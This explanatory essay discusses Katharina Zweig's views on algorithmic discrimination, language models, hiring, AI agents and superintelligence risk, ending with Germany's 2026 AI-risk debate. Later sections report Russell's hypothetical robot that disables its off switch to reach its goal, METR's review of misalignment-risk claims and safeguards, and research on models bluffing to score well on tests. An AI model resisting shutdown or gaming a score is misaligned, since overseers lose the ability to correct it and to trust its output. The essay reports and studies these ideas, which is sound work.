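Zweig, Marc Hauer and colleagues based their re:publica installation on a situation most visitors can imagine facing, in which an AI system decides on their loan application. They used decision trees to show that discrimination is hard to recognise. Visitors also learned how to disguise discrimination, and re:publica invited them to try it themselves.

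An invented example, which is an illustration and not the exhibit's own tree, shows how this can work. A bank receives applications from 100 women and 100 men. Its tree asks two questions:

1. Does the applicant work part-time? If so, reject.
2. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past two years? If so, reject. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose that 50 of the women and 10 of the men work part-time, and that one in five applicants has missed a payment, whatever their sex or working hours.

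| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for working part-time | 50 | 10 |
| Rejected for a missed payment | 10 | 18 |
| Approved | 40 | 72 |

The tree has no question about sex, yet the bank approves 72% of the men and only 40% of the women. Counting the results by sex reveals this gap at once, though someone who only reads the questions may miss it. The bank can still hide the gap by publishing figures only for full-time workers, because it approves 80% of both sexes in that group (40 of 50 women and 72 of 90 men). If the bank drops the first question, it approves 80 women and 80 men.

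The gap alone doesn't prove that the bank acted unfairly. If part-time workers default more often, the bank has a reason to ask the question, and people then have to judge whether that reason justifies the effect. If part-time workers repay as reliably as everyone else, the question only keeps out good customers, most of them women.

### Why leaving out sex may not help

In both of her 2019 talks, Zweig said that withholding a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't by itself prevent discrimination, and that the attribute may be important for better decisions. In the hiring version of her chart, she marked the applicants as women and men and showed that software that didn't have this information discriminated.

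This can happen even without a stand-in such as part-time work, if the same fact means different things in different groups. Suppose four years out of work usually means childcare for the women on the chart and repeated dismissal for the men. A single line for everybody then penalises the women for a gap that is weak evidence of how well they work.

She advised developers to train the system both with and without the sensitive attribute and compare the results. She also advised them to check the people who use the software for bias, both on their own and together with the machine. Comparing the two versions of the system can reveal a problem, but it doesn't settle whether the finished system may use the attribute. For example, EU law has barred insurers since December 2012 from charging women and men different premiums, even where their statistics differ.

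Zweig illustrated how much depends on the way a system is used with one that the Austrian employment service was testing. It sorted unemployed people by their chances of finding work and rated women, carers and people over 50 lower. People with high chances needed no help, those with middling chances received support, and the service considered support pointless for those with low chances. A woman therefore gained support if the software moved her from the high group to the middle one, but lost it if she was moved from the middle group to the low one. Zweig said that whether this was discrimination depended on the implementation.

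### What does the public need to know?

Zweig doesn't expect citizens to read code. She wants them to ask who chose the goal, who chose the data and what happens to people after the software has judged them. The Austrian developers had published their data sources, method and error rates, which Zweig called almost exemplary. She still had questions:

- How did the public tender come about?
- What exactly should the system improve in the whole process of helping people find work, and how will anybody measure that?
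- Do people learn their classification without having to go through an interview?

In Zweig's view, society must decide what a system should optimise whenever the system affects people's chances of taking part in society. It must also decide whether the data suit the question, since even accurate data show only part of reality, and how to detect and make up for discrimination. Programmers cannot answer these questions from the data. Their task is to find the rule that best meets the chosen goal and to report how often it fails.

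Zweig stresses how many small choices data scientists make on the way from data to a decision, and the public can't vote on each of them. She therefore also relies on works councils, consumer groups and media regulators, which she thinks need their own data scientists. She doesn't treat education as a substitute for law either. She told marbet that data protection often overwhelms even her, and that politicians should set uniform rules instead of leaving the job to citizens.

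London Speaker Bureau's *Katharina Anna Zweig* lists a 2017 teaching prize for the Socioinformatics course and the 2018 Theodor Heuss Medal, which she shared with other founders of AlgorithmWatch. A newer version of the bureau's biography credits her with three *Spiegel* bestsellers. The prizes and sales are evidence of esteem and reach, but they don't measure what her audiences learned or did differently afterwards, and people who buy such a book are probably interested in the subject already. A researcher could test her talks' effect by showing people an unfamiliar decision tree before and after a talk, and checking whether more of them spot the part-time question than in a group that heard a talk about something else.

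## What does she say about language models and superintelligence, and does it hold up?

At Christmas 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zweig and her daughter had the chatbot write a thank-you letter for a present. The letter was polite and complete, but it addressed the daughter's godmother with the formal *Sie*, so Zweig asked for the familiar *du*. This meant changing every pronoun and the verbs to match. Zweig doubted that ChatGPT could do it, but it made no mistakes. Near the start of her 2025 book, she asks whether it had understood her, because she would have said that a person who made the same changes had.

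Zweig's view of language models lies between those of two camps. The "Nachäffer" (aping) camp thinks a model merely repeats which words people use in which setting. The "Intelligenzbestien" (brainbox) camp, which she considers much larger, sees the first signs of thought. Zweig writes that the machines can't summarise, compare, understand or judge in the full human sense, though they do parts of all these things. She puts a tilde before a verb to show that the machine does only part of what the word means.

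She sounds harsher in SAATKORN's *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, the host's summary of their 2026 podcast conversation. The German version quotes her as saying that we read intelligence into the machine although it has none, which goes further than the book. The English version has the milder line that AI "does not know that it knows nothing".

### Do people read intelligence into machines?

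People confide in chatbots, and they did so long before chatbots were any good. Zweig's book has a chapter on ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It picked out keywords and turned the user's statements into questions, and some users confided in it as if it were a therapist.

Zweig objects to anthropomorphism on practical grounds. She argues that people who hear that software "understands" expect everything they would expect of a person, and that they can only use it well if they know what it really does. She also dislikes the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because a hallucination is a false perception. Like the psychologist Alessia McGowan, she prefers "confabulation", the term for what patients do when they invent things and believe them at that moment. This word correctly places the fault in the production of language, but it is also a human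 term, and it implies that the chatbot believes what it says.

However, observers' over-generosity can't explain everything language models do. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, who reported the result that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that mechanically tests whether each step follows from the ones before, however eloquent or clumsy the writing.

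Zweig likes Marvin Minsky's description of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The disproof fits that description. She also observes that people stop calling something "AI" once a machine succeeds at it, as they did with chess computers, which have been better than world champions since 1997. Taken literally, the German podcast line is an example of much the same thing.

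Whether the machine understood its proof is a separate question. Her book discusses the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of man and rulebook may understand Chinese, even if the man doesn't. A computer-checked proof can't settle that dispute. But the answers are equally good on either view, so anyone who wants to know what a machine can do has to test it.

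### Does a chatbot know when it is guessing?

A language model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, so the false ones sound just as assured. Zweig's examples include the journalist Hilmar Schmundt, whom a chatbot called Hitler's right-hand man after confusing him with his uncle. In another example, ChatGPT stated that the Australian politician Brian Hood had spent 30 months in prison for a corruption affair that he had actually exposed. She adds that these errors come from an old version that made relatively many mistakes.

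The book also discusses a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised in 2020. An octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns which replies usually follow which messages, well enough to join in the small talk. Then an islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't work out any useful advice. Today's models are less cut off from the world than the octopus, since many also learn from pictures and can run programs. Zweig found it "extremely impressive" that ChatGPT, using a phone camera, helped a blind man hail an available taxi in an OpenAI video.

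Her chapter on current limits includes the "reversal curse". Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" 33% of the time. Somebody who knows one of these facts normally knows the other, so the gap is good evidence that this model stored knowledge differently from people.

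Researchers can also test the claim that AI doesn't know that it knows nothing, by asking a model how sure it is of its answers and counting how often it is right. If it judges its own certainty accurately, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be correct. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models came close to this standard on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also learn to predict which questions they would get right, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task.

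In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the bluffing to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost three points, the expected gain from guessing at 75% confidence (0.75 points) would equal the expected loss (0.25 × 3), so guessing would raise the average score only above that level.

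A model can therefore contain usable information about its own uncertainty and still write everything in the same confident tone. Zweig's warning is right for people who read the answers, but her podcast statement is too strong as a general claim about the technology.

### Hiring and other value judgements

In her 2019 book, Zweig quoted a seller of software for predicting employees' performance, who proposed replacing feelings with data in the application process. In 2026 she objected that hiring decisions are complex value judgements. According to the German summary, machines are suited to these only to a very limited extent, while according to the English one, they are the decisions machines are "worst at".

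Zweig took a stricter position at the citizens' university in Heilbronn (in November 2025, judging by the next date in the series, March 2026). According to TUM Campus Heilbronn, she said AI should never make decisions, predict risks or evaluate school essays. She argued that a language model asked to evaluate an essay produces a text that looks like an evaluation but has no value judgement behind it. In an experiment she described, none of the suggested improvements suited the essay.

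According to the organisers' account, she also said that the machine measures features such as word choice and sentence length. This describes older essay-scoring programs better than language models, which learn to predict words. One failed experiment also can't support "never".

Hiring combines a value judgement about what makes a good employee with a forecast of which applicant will come closest. Zweig is right about the value judgement, however capable the machine becomes, but people are bad at the forecast. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled studies comparing experts who weighed facts about applicants in their heads with formulas that combined such facts mechanically. The formulas' forecasts correlated with job performance at 0.44 and the experts' at 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

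Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) had several language models match over 500 CVs to job descriptions, varying the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and women's names in only 11%.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with either a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the human interviews, and 17% more applicants started work and stayed at least 30 days. These results fit the German summary, which allows AI to support the hiring process, but are hard to reconcile with a blanket rule against using machines in hiring.

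### Who answers for the machine?

"That's technology, there's no entity behind it," Zweig said in Heilbronn. People often can't find out how a machine reached its decision, and she wants a person to take responsibility for it. Her demand is about how society should work, so better software doesn't refute it.

She tells the story of Steven Schwartz, an American lawyer who used ChatGPT for a court filing, for which it invented precedents. Schwartz hesitated when he couldn't find them, but trusted ChatGPT over himself, and his firm paid a $5,000 penalty. Zweig (2023) took the title of *Die KI war's!* from the excuse "the AI did it!", and the subtitle describes pitfalls "from absurd to deadly". The blurb on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online expresses the hope that algorithms will play by our rules rather than "their own", a way of speaking that her next book tries to correct.

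Hood's case is harder because no careless user contributed to the harm the chatbot caused. "Responsibility stays with people" doesn't specify which people, and her older chain of responsibility only lists who might be responsible.

Zweig is equally cautious about AI agents, software that uses a language model to act on somebody's behalf. In her example, an agent works out what a traveller needs for a trip to Iceland and books it step by step. She strongly advises against giving the agent a credit card, because people could trust it only if it could understand the traveller and think about the task.

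But people trust lifts, which understand nothing, because engineers have measured how rarely they fail. The error rate matters most for agents too. If an agent makes ten independent bookings for a trip and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole trip works out only about 60% of the time. At 99% per booking, it works out about 90% of the time. Understanding would help most with cases nobody foresaw. Zweig once tested a complaints bot that required an American phone number. When she explained that European numbers are different, it told her to enter the last ten digits.

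Agents have improved quickly since she wrote the book. In *Die Grundlagen der KI-Systeme sind wackelig*, Hergersberg (2026) calls them astonishingly good at communication and programming. Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, interviewed in the article, explains that language models get around their limits by using tools such as search engines and calculators, and that there are now hundreds of these tools. He still considers the foundations shaky and worries, among other things, about what happens when a tool gives the chatbot nonsense. Zweig's advice about the credit card is reasonable for anyone who can't check or reverse the bookings, whether or not the agent understands what Iceland is.

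### What if the bubble bursts?

Zweig also warns that the boom in language models could end badly. The two versions of the podcast summary differ again. In the English version she is "convinced" that the hype will collapse, while in the German version it might not last. In both, she is concerned that a crash would hurt AI applications and research that have little to do with chatbots.

History makes this plausible. Britain cut most of its university funding for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report in 1973. In the late 1980s, the market for expert systems, which relied on rules written by hand, collapsed. Zweig's book shows why such rules disappointed. Translation programs of the 1980s contained 50,000 to 80,000 rules, and one program turned "Das passt mir überhaupt nicht in den Kram" ("that doesn't suit me at all") into "That does not usually suit me in the stuff".

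But a crash would be poor evidence that language models don't work, because investors can pay too much for a technology that does what its makers promise. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, and the internet kept growing.

### Superintelligence and the call for a pause

Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Zweig devoted a chapter of her 2019 book to "strong AI", roughly AI with a general intelligence like ours. In the 2025 book, she reports a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence could arrive in a few years, fix the climate and build a colony on Mars. She remarks that Altman has his own goals as the head of a company.

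She then turns to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It includes the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Zweig quotes the letter at some length, including the clarification that it isn't a call to stop all AI development. She comments that people have thought AI systems dangerous for decades, and that this has more to do with "us as humans" than with the systems. She doesn't say there whether she supports a pause.

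In Heilbronn she went further and rejected the fear that AI will "kill us humans or take away our jobs". She argued that machines have no intelligence comparable to ours and can't adapt to changing situations. She expected them to take over about 80% of the routine processes that fill 20% of working time, or about 16% of all working time. That estimate leaves out work that isn't routine, such as solving open problems in mathematics.

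She doesn't call superintelligence impossible in any of these statements. Her point about decades of fear explains why people might worry without good reason, but nobody can tell from old false alarms whether the present systems are safe.

### Can software be dangerous if it only calculates?

Zweig's book mentions a common supposition that a machine able to do everything humans can would also need consciousness. The case for worrying about capable AI doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot would find that disabling its off switch helps. The robot would need a goal that leaves out something people care about and enough planning skill to achieve that goal, but not a fear of death or understanding in Searle's sense.

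Such a system can therefore be safe because it lacks skill, and become more dangerous as it gains it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took a similar view in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good goals. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

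This supports Zweig's calm about the models of mid-2026, but not about AI models in general. If limited ability is the main protection, it weakens as models become more capable. The poor adaptability she points to is the same kind of protection, and nobody can assume it will last.

### The German debate of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the general press was covering the fear of superintelligence. In *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst*, Löpfe (2026) wrote on the Swiss site watson that more people feared human extinction and that several insiders were warning of it. In October guests on the television talk show *Markus Lanz*, including the researcher Hans Uszkoreit, argued about the risks of AI. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger (2026) ran an article headlined *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?").

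The Berlin newspaper *taz* carried much of the opposition. In *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (Bergt, 2026), the researcher Theresa Züger called irresponsibility the main problem, and the introduction accused technology bosses of talking about the end of humanity to shift responsibility. *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* (Sander, 2026) called the extinction claim ridiculous and the real threat far more immediate. Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics, was more careful in *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?* (Bergt, 2026). She found it hard to compare AI with wars or the climate crisis, and said AI was dangerous, though in a different way than usually described.

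Züger's complaint resembles SAATKORN's summary of Zweig's position, that the real risk is our willingness to hand over responsibility for human decisions. The complaint is a fair reason to distrust what company bosses say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and Bengio and Russell, who signed the 2023 letter, were university researchers.

Another charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. One version of the headline on Sander's article calls such talk a diversion by Anthropic. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich had already tested for this effect in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. But the experiments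 measured what individuals thought shortly after reading a few headlines. Talk of extinction may still crowd out present harms in parliaments and newsrooms, where time is limited.
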